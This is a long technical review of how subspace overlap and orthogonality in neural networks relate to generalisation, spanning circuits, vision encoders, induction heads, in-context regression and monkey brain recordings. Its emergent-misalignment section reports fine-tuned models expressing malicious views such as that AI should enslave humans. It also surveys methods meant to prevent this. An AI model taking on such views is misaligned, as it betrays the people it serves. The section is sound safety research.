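When circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP sublayers, removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Addition was an exception. Removing only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Circuits made up of neurons were much more specific to their task, but the neurons in them varied greatly between examples of the same task.

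These results also affect how to interpret earlier evidence of shared circuits. According to Li and Subramani, Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit were also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. If unrelated tasks also share most of their components, this overlap may only reflect general machinery that nearly every task needs, rather than a shared algorithm. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP sublayers.

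Whether two tasks appear to use separate computations thus depends partly on the size of the units. Removing a whole head or MLP sublayer can make two tasks look inseparable even though they rely on different directions within it. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, which are learned directions used to describe a hidden state as a sum of a few active parts. In Gemma-2-2B, these circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent between examples.

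## Do models with more orthogonal representations generalise better?

One way to answer this is to compare many models. Uselis and colleagues measured how closely pretrained vision encoders match the geometry in their theorem, in which a representation is a sum of orthogonal components, one for each factor. They surveyed three families of transformers: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone.

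The test images come from datasets that contain every combination of a few factors. dSprites, for example, has simple figures in three shapes, ten colours, six sizes, ten orientations and ten positions along each axis, for 180,000 combinations. MPI3D has 64,800 images of objects with seven factors, and PUG-Animal has 39,168 images of animals that differ in kind, background, size and texture.

### Measuring how well the factors add up

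To find the vector for "red", Uselis and colleagues subtract the mean of all image vectors from each image vector and average the results over all red images. Every shape and size appears equally often among the red images, so the other factors cancel out. The same procedure gives a vector for every value of every factor. Adding up the vectors for an image's factor values gives a prediction of that image's vector. The fit is again measured by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared prediction error to the total squared distance from the mean. A value of 1 means that every image vector, after subtracting the mean, is exactly the sum of its factor vectors.

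This number can be misleading if one factor accounts for most of the variation. Suppose an encoder produces these vectors:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (10, 2) | (10, −2) |
| Blue | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) |

No classifier can distinguish a blue square from a blue circle here. Averaging gives (10, 0) for red and (0, 1) for square, which predicts (10, 1) for a red square instead of (10, 2). Every prediction is off by 1, but the differences between colours are so large that R² is still 0.99. Whitening evens out the variance, which lowers R² to 0.75. In one of Uselis and colleagues' examples, where the vectors contain no information about the second factor, whitening reduces R² from 0.991 to 0.564.

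An encoder also represents much information unrelated to the factors in the dataset. So before whitening, Uselis and colleagues train a linear readout for each factor and keep only the part of each image vector that lies in the span of the readout weights.

Across the three datasets, whitened R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for the pretrained encoders and 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network. These ranges overlap, but on each dataset every pretrained encoder scored higher than the untrained network. The sum of factor vectors describes the pretrained encoders only partly, and the remainder is spread over many directions rather than concentrated in a small subspace.

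### Accuracy on new combinations

Uselis and colleagues then trained readouts on 10% of the combinations (18,000 for dSprites) and tested them on combinations not used in training. Accuracy is averaged over the factors, so a correct colour prediction counts even if the shape prediction for the same image is wrong.

Encoders with a higher R² had higher accuracy on all three datasets, and the untrained network had the lowest R² and accuracy. The relationship held for training sets containing 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where nearly all encoders had close to perfect accuracy.

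The readouts had not been trained on these combinations, but the encoders may have been, since they were trained on very large image collections. Another test, using CLIP-style models, comes closer to OOD generalisation in the usual sense. These models can use the vector of a caption, such as "A picture of a small object", as a ready-made readout. With such readouts, the relationship also appeared on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a set of images described by an adjective and a noun. Both datasets came out after the CLIP models and contain many combinations that are unlikely to occur in captions.

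This correlation may not be causal. The encoders differ in size, from about 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and in training data, either of which could improve both R² and accuracy. The two measures are also not independent, because the readouts determine both accuracy and the part of the image vectors on which R² is computed. An encoder may therefore look more additive only because readouts learn the right directions from it.

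Most importantly, R² measures how well hidden states can be written as sums of factor vectors, not whether those vectors are orthogonal. In the earlier rhombus example, every state is exactly a sum of two factor vectors, so R² is 1 whatever the angle between them. Whitening can even make such factors orthogonal. An encoder with strongly overlapping factors could therefore get a perfect score. The correlation supports the claim that additive representations go with better generalisation, but it would be the same if linearly independent factors were enough, even if they weren't orthogonal.

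### The angles between factors

Uselis and colleagues measured the angles separately, in the unwhitened space. For each factor, they subtracted the average of its value vectors from each one, scaled the results to length 1 and took the mean absolute cosine with the vectors of every other factor. This mean was 0.09 to 0.12 in the pretrained encoders and 0.32 in an untrained one.

Random directions in spaces of 384 to 1,280 dimensions, the range of these encoders, have a mean absolute cosine of 0.02 to 0.04. The factors in the pretrained encoders overlap about three or four times as much. Training seems to reduce the overlap, but an untrained network may start with high overlap because its outputs all vary along the same few directions. Training could then have lowered the overlap from 0.32 just by spreading the outputs over more dimensions, with no special pressure to separate colour from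 shape.

They also compared these figures with the similarity between values of the same factor, which was 0.53 to 0.55. This comparison is less informative than it looks because similarity within a factor depends partly on how many values the factor has. Subtracting the average makes the two vectors of a two-valued factor point in opposite directions, so their absolute cosine is always 1. Three equally distinct values give 0.5. When a factor has many values, the contrast can shrink. For one CLIP model on ImageNet-AO, with 80 nouns and 80 adjectives, the similarity was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

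The survey correlates accuracy with R², not with these cosines, so it does not show whether equally additive encoders generalise better when their factors are more orthogonal.

A smaller experiment suggests that the geometry can arise even when training does not explicitly reward generalisation to new combinations. Uselis and colleagues removed the encoder and directly optimised one vector per combination, together with the readouts. They used all combinations if there were at most 100,000, and otherwise a random sample of 100,000. R² was at least 0.7 in most settings, and the overlap between factors fell as the number of factors grew. In Jiang and colleagues' model of language, ordinary training also moved the factors towards orthogonality without rewarding such generalisation.

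### What may carry over to language models

The measurements could carry over most easily to the last hidden state of a language model, where a linear layer also produces the output. This would require texts that vary in known factors, such as tense, topic and sentiment, but the texts would not have to cover every combination. ImageNet-AO has only 3,243 usable images for 6,400 possible pairs of adjective and noun, so Uselis and colleagues could not find the factor vectors by averaging and solved a system of linear equations instead.

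It is less clear whether the correlation would hold for language tasks. The vision tests, like the theorem, cover only linear readouts that identify one factor at a time, whereas many language tasks depend on how factors combine, for example on who did what to whom.

Neither Uselis and colleagues nor the fine-tuning studies discussed next varied the angles between factors while keeping the training data the same. Some of the fine-tuning studies do restrict what training can change in the model, so they can at least test whether limiting certain directions affects how far a learned behaviour spreads.

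### Emergent misalignment

Generalisation is not always desirable. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1.

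Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, say for teaching purposes, so the code alone does not explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers affects what the model learns. The effect was stronger when test questions were formatted more like the training data.

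Narrow training and its broad effects seem to involve common directions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared the shifts in hidden states that fine-tuning causes on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the two subspaces. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned models have similar misalignment directions, and that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads are in the same locations in every model.

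If the unwanted behaviour depends on a few directions that the narrow task does not need, blocking those directions during fine-tuning should not harm performance on the task.

### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned the model to give incorrect financial advice, aiming for it to behave normally otherwise. They used sparse-autoencoder features as the directions to block.

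They first selected 20 features in layer 20:

1. They compared the original model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts and kept the features whose activity had changed most.
2. They steered both models along each of these features. A feature passed if it could make the original model misaligned and the misaligned model behave better.
3. They ranked the remaining features by the strongest effect that each could have before more than a set share of the answers, for example 10%, became incoherent.

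They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained, z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength. If z₀ is 2, an activity of 5 adds 9λ to the loss, while an activity of 1 adds nothing. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

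Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of test prompts. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong penalty cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any additional incoherence.

Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the training data contained bad advice on other subjects or vulnerable code. Averaged over six domains, one setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while the model's success at its narrow task fell by only 4%. Penalising random features, or just the ones that had changed most, had at most a partial effect, so the benefit depends on which features are penalised, not just on restraining the model. The method also gave a better trade-off than four alternatives, including a penalty on any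 departure from the original model's output.

This experiment tests causes, unlike the survey of vision encoders. The training data stay the same, and using the penalty to restrict certain directions changes the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. This supports the claim that movement along these directions contributes to emergent misalignment. Performance on the narrow task hardly fell, so the model can learn that task without strengthening these directions.

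But this doesn't show that the narrow task and the broad misalignment occupy orthogonal subspaces. The penalty limits how far a hidden state moves along certain directions, but it doesn't constrain the angle between those directions and the ones for financial advice. The result could be the same with overlapping directions if the model has another way to represent the advice. The features also can't all be orthogonal to each other, because the autoencoder has more than 60,000 of them in a 4,096-dimensional space.

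Misalignment also gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Replacing the layer-20 hidden state with the original model's during generation eliminated the misalignment, which suggests that the signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could steer the behaviour, and penalising both the old and new features kept misalignment lower. Blocking a fixed set of directions can therefore delay an unwanted generalisation without preventing it, because further training can produce it through other directions.

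Ustaomeroglu and Qu mention *Steering out-of-distribution generalization with concept ablation fine-tuning* (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) among the other methods that constrain a model's internal representations during training. They say their own approach differs because it finds the relevant features automatically instead of starting from concepts chosen in advance.

### Making weight updates orthogonal

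Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests through safety training may also make it worse at other things. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* by making each weight update orthogonal to directions that matter for general abilities.

The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient of the safety loss and r the gradient of a loss on other data, such as questions about facts. A small step of size η along −g changes the other loss by about −η(r·g), so it raises that loss if r·g is negative. The method removes the part of g that lies along r. For example, if r = (−1, 0) and g = (3, 4), an ordinary step raises the other loss by 3η and lowers the safety loss by 25η. The method changes g to (0, 4), so the step still lowers the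 safety loss by 16η but leaves the other loss unchanged, to a first approximation.

Sun and colleagues used two such reference gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each computed from about 200 examples. They recomputed the gradients every few steps because the gradients change as the weights do. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better.

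| Benchmark | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Safety in realistic chats (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Projection almost completely preserved the ability to follow instructions, but general knowledge fell slightly more than with ordinary training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, projection reduced the loss on IFEval from 24 points to 10, but the WildChat score was 45.8 instead of 59.4.

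The average relative change over ten benchmarks makes the method look better than this. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised that average from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama. Much of the increase comes from SimpleQA, where all scores are so low that a gain of a few points is a very large relative change. Without SimpleQA, the average would rise only from 47.1% to 48.5% in Qwen and would fall from 31.4% to 28.6% in Llama. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

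Still, which directions the projection removes seems to matter. Qwen trained only on pairs of answers scored 1.6 on SimpleQA without projection, 1.9 with the helpfulness gradient removed and 3.2 with the truthfulness gradient removed. When the gradients were computed only once, at the beginning, it scored 1.5, so a fixed subspace did not help on this benchmark.

This is the closest of these studies to an experiment on orthogonality, because it imposes orthogonality and compares the result with ordinary training on the same safety data. But the orthogonality is between changes to the weights, which is different from orthogonality between hidden states. The simplest change to a weight matrix makes it read along one direction x and write along another direction u, which we can write as uxᵀ. The dot product of two such changes, uxᵀ and vyᵀ, is

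(u·v)(x·y)

This is zero if the two changes read along orthogonal directions, even when they write along the same one. Suppose safety training makes a layer respond to requests about weapons, another change makes it respond to requests about history, and these inputs are orthogonal. The two changes are then orthogonal too, even if both push the hidden state in the same direction.

The experiment mainly measures whether old abilities survive, not whether the new behaviour extends correctly to unfamiliar inputs. The exception is a test with an automated attack that searches for prompts that break through a model's refusals. After training on pairs of answers, the attack succeeded in 24% of cases with projection and 54% without it. After training on example answers, it succeeded in 26% with projection and 32% without it. Those prompts are unusual, but one type of attack on one model is a narrow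 test of OOD behaviour.

### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They tested whether safety has its own subspace in the weights or hidden states of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

For the weights, the researchers subtracted the original model from its safety-trained version and found the directions along which each weight matrix had changed most. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should affect them more than useful fine-tuning does. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning on 4,000 harmful examples and, separately, on 20,000 mathematics problems. About the same share of the weight changes fell along these directions in both cases, and this share grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did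 for random subspaces.

Keeping only the part of a change that lies in the top directions tended to preserve more of its effect on both mathematical ability and harmfulness than keeping a random part of the same size. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to these directions. But the difference from random parts could be small. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the top three quarters of the directions gave a score of 1.90, keeping a random three quarters of the same directions gave 1.92, and using directions from a random matrix gave 1.83.

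They also tried to remove harm from a model fine-tuned on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, by projecting the change in the weights onto the space orthogonal to the safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability, which fell faster than when they removed random directions. So in this case, making the change orthogonal to a candidate safety subspace did not separate the useful part of what the model learned from the harmful part.

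#### Overlap in weights and hidden states

A safety subspace might exist elsewhere, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the different weight changes, using the same overlap measure as Yan and colleagues. All pairs overlapped more than expected for random subspaces. But harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with useful fine-tuning. One would expect it to overlap most with the original safety training, since the two affect safety in opposite ways.

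They applied the same measure to hidden states from mathematics problems and from two sets of harmful prompts, with 5,000 prompts in each set. The harmful prompts overlapped with the mathematics problems by more than the baseline, and sometimes by more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model processes harmful prompts mostly in a separate subspace. They are weaker evidence about whether small separate subspaces exist. The overlap measure compares the directions in which hidden states vary most, and almost any two sets of prompts share some of those directions, as the evidence on uneven variance showed. The random baseline assumes that hidden states vary equally in all directions. A direction that accounts for 1% of the variation could control refusals but hardly affect the overlap.

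Ustaomeroglu and Qu's control experiment supports the same conclusion. The features that changed most during fine-tuning were a poor choice for blocking misalignment, and finding better ones required steering tests. Large changes and large overlaps therefore don't reliably show which directions a behaviour depends on.

The failure to remove harm by projection also contradicts the results of Sun and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because the two studies used different kinds of subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues derived a fixed subspace from earlier safety training and removed it after fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues derived their subspace from the abilities they wanted to protect and updated it throughout training. When they kept it fixed, the benefit for factual questions disappeared.

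## When does generalisation depend on shared subspaces?

A layer can use what an earlier layer has written only if it reads along some of the same directions. Some kinds of generalisation therefore depend on two subspaces being aligned, even though overlap has so far appeared mostly as a source of interference.

### How an induction head copies

Suppose that a text mentions someone called Ada Quill and later mentions "Ada" again. A model that has never encountered this name can still predict "Quill". Treating each name as one token, it can do so with attention heads in two layers:

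1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The position of "Quill" then also holds a record that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" compares the current token with the records at earlier positions. It finds a match at "Quill" and attends to it.
3. The induction head copies "Quill" to the current position, which makes it more likely as the next token.

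For example, suppose the first two coordinates of the hidden state encode the current token, with "Ada" as (1, 0) and "Quill" as (0, 1), and the next two encode the preceding token in the same way. After the early layer, the position of "Quill" holds (0, 1, 1, 0). The induction head takes the dot product of the current token "Ada", (1, 0), with the last two coordinates at each earlier position, which gives 1 at "Quill" and 0 at the first "Ada".

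This circuit needs both separation and alignment. If the heads also used the first two coordinates for the record, "Quill" would become (1, 1), and the induction head could not tell a position that follows "Ada" from one that contains it. If the early head wrote the record into two extra coordinates that the induction head doesn't read, every score would be 0. Huang and Hahn found separate blocks for current and preceding tokens in GPT-2 Small, which is consistent with the need for separation.

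The second requirement concerns the weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) explains that a head's QK matrix determines where it moves information from, and its OV matrix determines what it moves. If the preceding token has embedding y, the early head writes W_OV y. For a current token with embedding x, the induction head's score is then

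xᵀ W_QK W_OV y

If the product W_QK W_OV is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is roughly proportional to x·y. If the embeddings also have similar lengths, every token matches itself best, whether it is common or rare. A model with such weights can copy sequences that are quite unlike its training data.

### A sudden alignment during training

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, observed how these weights develop in a small transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, including a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice, and some tokens were much more common than others. In the OOD test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens.

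At first, the model learned only which tokens were common, which reduced its error on the training distribution but not on the out-of-distribution test. Around step 2,000, both errors fell abruptly. A one-layer model never got past the first phase.

The two layers became aligned at the same time. Song and colleagues compared the ten directions to which the first layer writes most strongly with the ten from which the second layer reads most strongly. Their score is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. In 128 dimensions, two random ten-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.5. The score stayed close to its value at random initialisation and then rose sharply. A single good match is enough for a high score, but an average over the directions gave similar results. The diagonal of W_QK W_OV also became much stronger when the score rose, as the copying rule requires.

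The first-layer head attended to the previous token even in completely random sequences, and the second layer matched identical tokens. Two components can therefore perform different operations while relying on a shared subspace.

The training data also had to be varied enough. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the model did not generalise well within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise a small pool. Similarly, Yan and colleagues' models needed many tasks before they began to extrapolate.

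Alignment is necessary because the second layer cannot match records that it doesn't read. Without this explanation, the simultaneous changes would be weak evidence of causation. The alignment is not specific to OOD inputs, because the model learned a rule that reduced its error on both distributions. Song and colleagues do not explain why the shared subspace emerges during training.

### The common bridge hypothesis

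A large language model has many previous-token heads and induction heads. Each pair could communicate through its own subspace, but Song and colleagues propose that they all use the same one. In the ideal form of this "common bridge representation hypothesis", a low-dimensional subspace V satisfies

V = span(W_OV,j) = span(W_QK,kᵀ)

for every relevant early head j and later head k. The early heads write only to V, and the later heads match only what they find there. Song and colleagues expect real models to follow this equation only approximately.

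One test was to exchange weights between heads. An average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads were identified per model. Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads only slightly reduced the probability of copying correctly, while replacing them with those of random other heads reduced it considerably. Shuffling the OV matrices among the previous-token heads gave a similar result. If each pair of heads had its own subspace, shuffling should have reduced correct copying much more.

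They also estimated V from the induction heads' QK matrices and restricted what a quarter of all heads in the model could read. V made up about 7% of the dimensions in GPT-2 (50 dimensions) and 5% in the other models. Copying accuracy fell sharply when the heads could not read from V, but fell only slightly when V was all they could read. The second result is more informative, because it shows that so few dimensions were almost enough for copying. Some damage from removing V is unsurprising, since V consists of the directions that induction heads read most strongly.

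#### Prompts with arbitrary symbols

Song and colleagues then tested whether induction heads matter for less mechanical tasks. In one task, the model sorts words into sports, plants and animals after seeing a few examples. The OOD version replaces the category names with arbitrary strings, so "@%" might mean "sport". The OOD version of another task replaces people's names with such strings. Removing 50 induction heads greatly reduced accuracy on the OOD versions but had little effect on the ordinary ones. Zhong suggests in a blog post that models can rely on memorised facts for ordinary prompts, but must combine these facts with induction heads when the symbols are new.

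The results for arithmetic word problems do not follow this division. Song and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a version of it with random numbers and symbols in place of names and objects. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Problems | No heads removed | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
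| Llama-2-70B | Original | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama-2-70B | With symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama-3-70B | Original | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B | With symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

The model also relies heavily on induction heads for the original problems, possibly because it has to copy intermediate results into later steps. It does not use these heads only for unfamiliar inputs. The experiment removed whole heads, so it is more direct evidence that induction heads matter than that a shared subspace does.

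#### Evidence from other circuits

A common bridge may not exist in every model. Bushnaq and colleagues studied heads with previous-token behaviour and found that they wrote to subspaces that overlapped little or no more than random ones. Attending to the previous token therefore does not by itself make heads write to the same subspace. This result is not directly comparable with Song and colleagues' result, because they selected heads that work together in copying, and because a head's OV matrix can serve several purposes.

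Alignment between writing and reading also occurs outside copying. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) located subspaces that hold information needed for an answer, then measured how strongly each head's weights read from them. Heads in later layers aligned with these subspaces.

The same intermediate result can also serve different tasks. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examined prompts in which Gemma-2-27B must infer a country before answering. One prompt might name a university in Italy and require the country's calling code, while another names a city in Spain and requires the country's capital. Copying the output of certain attention heads from the first prompt to the second should make "Rome" more likely, because the copied output specifies Italy but the second prompt still requires a capital. This kind of transfer occurred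 across different types of question, and groups of heads tended to have stronger effects than single heads. Later steps can evidently use the country regardless of how the model inferred it or which fact about it the prompt requires.

### Tasks inside and outside the span

In-context regression shows how a model can generalise by applying one operation to several subspaces. As in Yan and colleagues' regression experiment, the model has to infer the weights w in y = w·x from noisy examples. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies which new tasks the model can solve if the values of w in its training tasks come from only a few subspaces. These subspaces contain possible values of w, not hidden states.

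Suppose that w has three entries. Half of the training tasks have the form (a, 0, 0) and half have the form (0, b, 0), where a and b come from a standard normal distribution. The model never trains on a task like (3, 4, 0), which depends on two inputs.

Kwon and colleagues analyse a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step of ordinary attention. Given n examples, this layer can average the products yᵢxᵢ. If the entries of x are independent standard normal variables, the average approaches w as the prompt gets longer. The layer then multiplies the average by a learned matrix and takes the dot product with the new input.

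With a limited number of examples the average is noisy, so the best matrix shrinks it most in directions where the tasks vary least. If the training tasks have variance s along a direction, the matrix multiplies that part of the average by

s / (s + (s + T + σ²)/n)

where T is the total variance of the tasks over all directions and σ² is the variance of the noise in y. In the example, T is 1 and s is 0.5 along each of the first two axes. Without noise in y, the factor is 0.9 for 27 examples and approaches 1 for longer prompts. Along the third axis, s is 0, so the factor is 0 however long the prompt is.

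With long prompts, the layer therefore recovers (3, 4, 0) and any other mixture of the first two axes, but it also returns (3, 4, 0) when the true vector is (3, 4, 12).

#### The theorem and its assumptions

Kwon and colleagues prove that, for long enough prompts, the expected squared error on tasks from any mixture of the training subspaces comes as close as desired to σ², the lowest possible value. The theorem covers any number of mutually orthogonal training subspaces that have the same dimension and occur equally often. It assumes linear regression with standard normal inputs and a single layer of linear attention whose weights minimise the training loss.

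The layer succeeds partly because it is simple. Its best matrix depends only on the variances and covariances of the training tasks, which are the same whether the tasks lie on the two axes or are spread evenly over the plane they span with the same total variance. A predictor that made full use of the training data would treat every task as lying on one of the two axes. Given examples from the task (3, 4, 0), it would use the better-fitting axis and get the task wrong. A more powerful model could therefore fit its training distribution better but generalise worse, like a model that retrieves memorised tasks.

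Experiments suggest that this need not happen in larger transformers. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on tasks from two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces. With long prompts, its error was close to zero for mixtures at every angle between them. Similarly, when the tasks were curves instead of lists of weights, a model trained on multiples of three cosine functions, one function at a time, could also handle their mixtures. Training on only one of the functions did not have this effect.

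#### Outside the span

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, also calculated the error for tasks that leave the span. If the test tasks come from a subspace tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the expected squared error for long prompts is

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the dimension of the span. For q = 2 and no noise in y, the error is 0.5 at 30 degrees and 2 at 90 degrees, the same as for a model that always answers 0. Their GPT-2 model approached the predicted errors as well.

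The boundary is this sharp only because the training tasks don't vary outside the span. In the proof, that variation shrinks to zero before the prompts become long. By the formula for the single layer, any fixed amount of variation would be enough if the prompts were long enough. For example, if the tasks also had a variance of 0.001 along the third axis, the layer would need about 9,000 examples to reach a factor of 0.9 in that direction.

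The angle between the training subspaces also affects how many examples a prompt needs. Linear independence is enough in the limit of many examples, because two axes 10 degrees apart span the same plane as two perpendicular ones, and the layer can still learn to recover every task in that plane. But when the axes are 10 degrees apart, the training tasks vary little along one direction of the plane, and reaching a factor of 0.9 along that direction takes about 1,200 examples, compared with 27 when the axes are perpendicular.

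The span of the training tasks does not fully explain when nonlinear transformers generalise. Even a small cap of a sphere spans the whole space, yet in the experiment described earlier, transformers trained on tasks from a small cap failed on tasks near the opposite pole. The training subspaces of Kwon and colleagues include the negative of each task vector, which small caps do not, and this may explain the different results.

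Yan and colleagues found that extrapolation uses directions outside the plane of task vectors. Their unfamiliar tasks were still inside the span of their large pool of regression tasks, because that pool covered all six dimensions of w. These two facts are compatible because the plane lies in the hidden-state space and the span lies in the space of w.

#### Overlap between training tasks

Kwon and colleagues' theorem on generalisation does not require the training subspaces to overlap, but overlap can speed up training. If two subspaces share some directions, the layer learns those first, because tasks from both provide a signal there, and then quickly learns the rest. Compared with drawing tasks from the whole span at once, this is predicted to shorten the slowest phase by at most about 17%, when the subspaces share about 17% of their dimensions. The calculation assumes very small initial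 weights and approximates the training dynamics. A GPT-2 model trained on two related kinds of regression also learned the shared part first.

### Telling items apart and transferring a rule

Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem in the brain. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from 929 neurons in five reward-related regions of macaque brains. The monkeys saw two gambles for juice, one after the other on opposite sides of a screen, and chose one by looking at it.

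To choose well, a monkey has to remember which value belongs to which side. Suppose that neural activity were a sum of one vector for value and another for position. A good offer on the left and a poor one on the right would then produce

(good + left) + (poor + right)

which is the same total as for a poor offer on the left and a good one on the right. Confusing these two cases is called misbinding. The brain can avoid it by encoding the value of left and right offers along different directions.

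But if those directions are orthogonal, a readout trained to detect good offers on the left gives no signal about offers on the right. The table shows the trade-off for two directions of equal strength.

| Cosine between the left and right directions | Signal from right offers in a readout along the left direction | Noise in a readout that separates simultaneous offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
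| 0.5 | 50% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2.29 |
| 1 | 100% | Cannot separate them |

When the cosine between the left and right value subspaces is 0.5, half of the signal carries over to the other side, while separating the two offers adds only 15% to the noise. The same activity can therefore support both generalisation across sides and separation of the offers, but this takes two readouts, because a readout that cancels the right offer cannot also be used to read that offer's value.

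Johnston and colleagues found this intermediate geometry in most regions. In all five regions, the correlation between the left and right value directions was lower than expected for identical directions. It was above zero in every region except the posterior cingulate cortex, which seems to specialise in keeping positions separate. The ventral striatum represented value in nearly the same way for both sides.

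Their theory measures how much of the difference between good and poor offers is common to both sides and how much is specific to each side. A larger specific part makes misbinding rarer but transfer harder, while a larger common part makes transfer easier. They used these measurements to predict how well a classifier trained on left offers would work on right ones. The classifier's actual performance was almost identical to the predictions and better than chance in every region.

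The geometry also depended on what the brain had to do at the time. A newly presented offer had a similar code whether it came first or second. But while the second offer was on the screen, all five regions encoded the remembered value of the first offer in a subspace orthogonal to the one for the second offer's value. The complete separation surprised Johnston and colleagues, who suggest it may help the monkey compare the two values.

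In two of the three regions with enough simultaneously recorded neurons, activity before poor choices shifted towards the pattern for the opposite assignment of values to sides. This suggests a link to behaviour, but the analysis used only 12 recording sessions, and the researchers did not manipulate the neurons. The transfer result concerns a classifier applied to the recordings, so it doesn't show that the monkeys themselves learned something on one side and applied it to the other.

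### What to separate and what to share

Whether overlap between subspaces helps generalisation depends on how the information is used. Separate subspaces limit interference between factors that vary independently, such as colour and shape or the values of two offers. But when a later step of a computation uses the result of an earlier one, it must read from the subspace to which the earlier step writes. And when one rule applies to several items, a readout learned on one item transfers to another only if their representations overlap.

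Networks trained on several tasks can develop both shared and nearly orthogonal subspaces. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 artificial networks, each trained on five choice tasks. While a cue indicated the task, activity for four of the tasks occupied largely overlapping subspaces, with one extra dimension for a task that had a third option. The fifth task, which presented its options one after another and required memory, had a subspace nearly orthogonal to the others.

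In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) found that when monkeys switched between three related tasks, the same neural subspaces represented the relevant information in several of them, though each task engaged these subspaces differently. According to the review *Cognitive Control*, the shared components included judging a colour category and choosing a response, and the subspaces generalised best in the lateral prefrontal cortex. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that greater subspace overlap in the medial prefrontal cortex correlated with better performance on a memory task, but overlap in the posterior parietal cortex did not.

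In *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, Menghi, Kacar and colleagues (2021) gave people pairs of tasks that either did or did not depend on a common subspace of the inputs. Sharing a subspace led either to better performance on the second task or to a positive correlation between performance on the two. A neural network with minimal capacity behaved similarly, but networks with more capacity showed no such transfer, even when the tasks shared a subspace.

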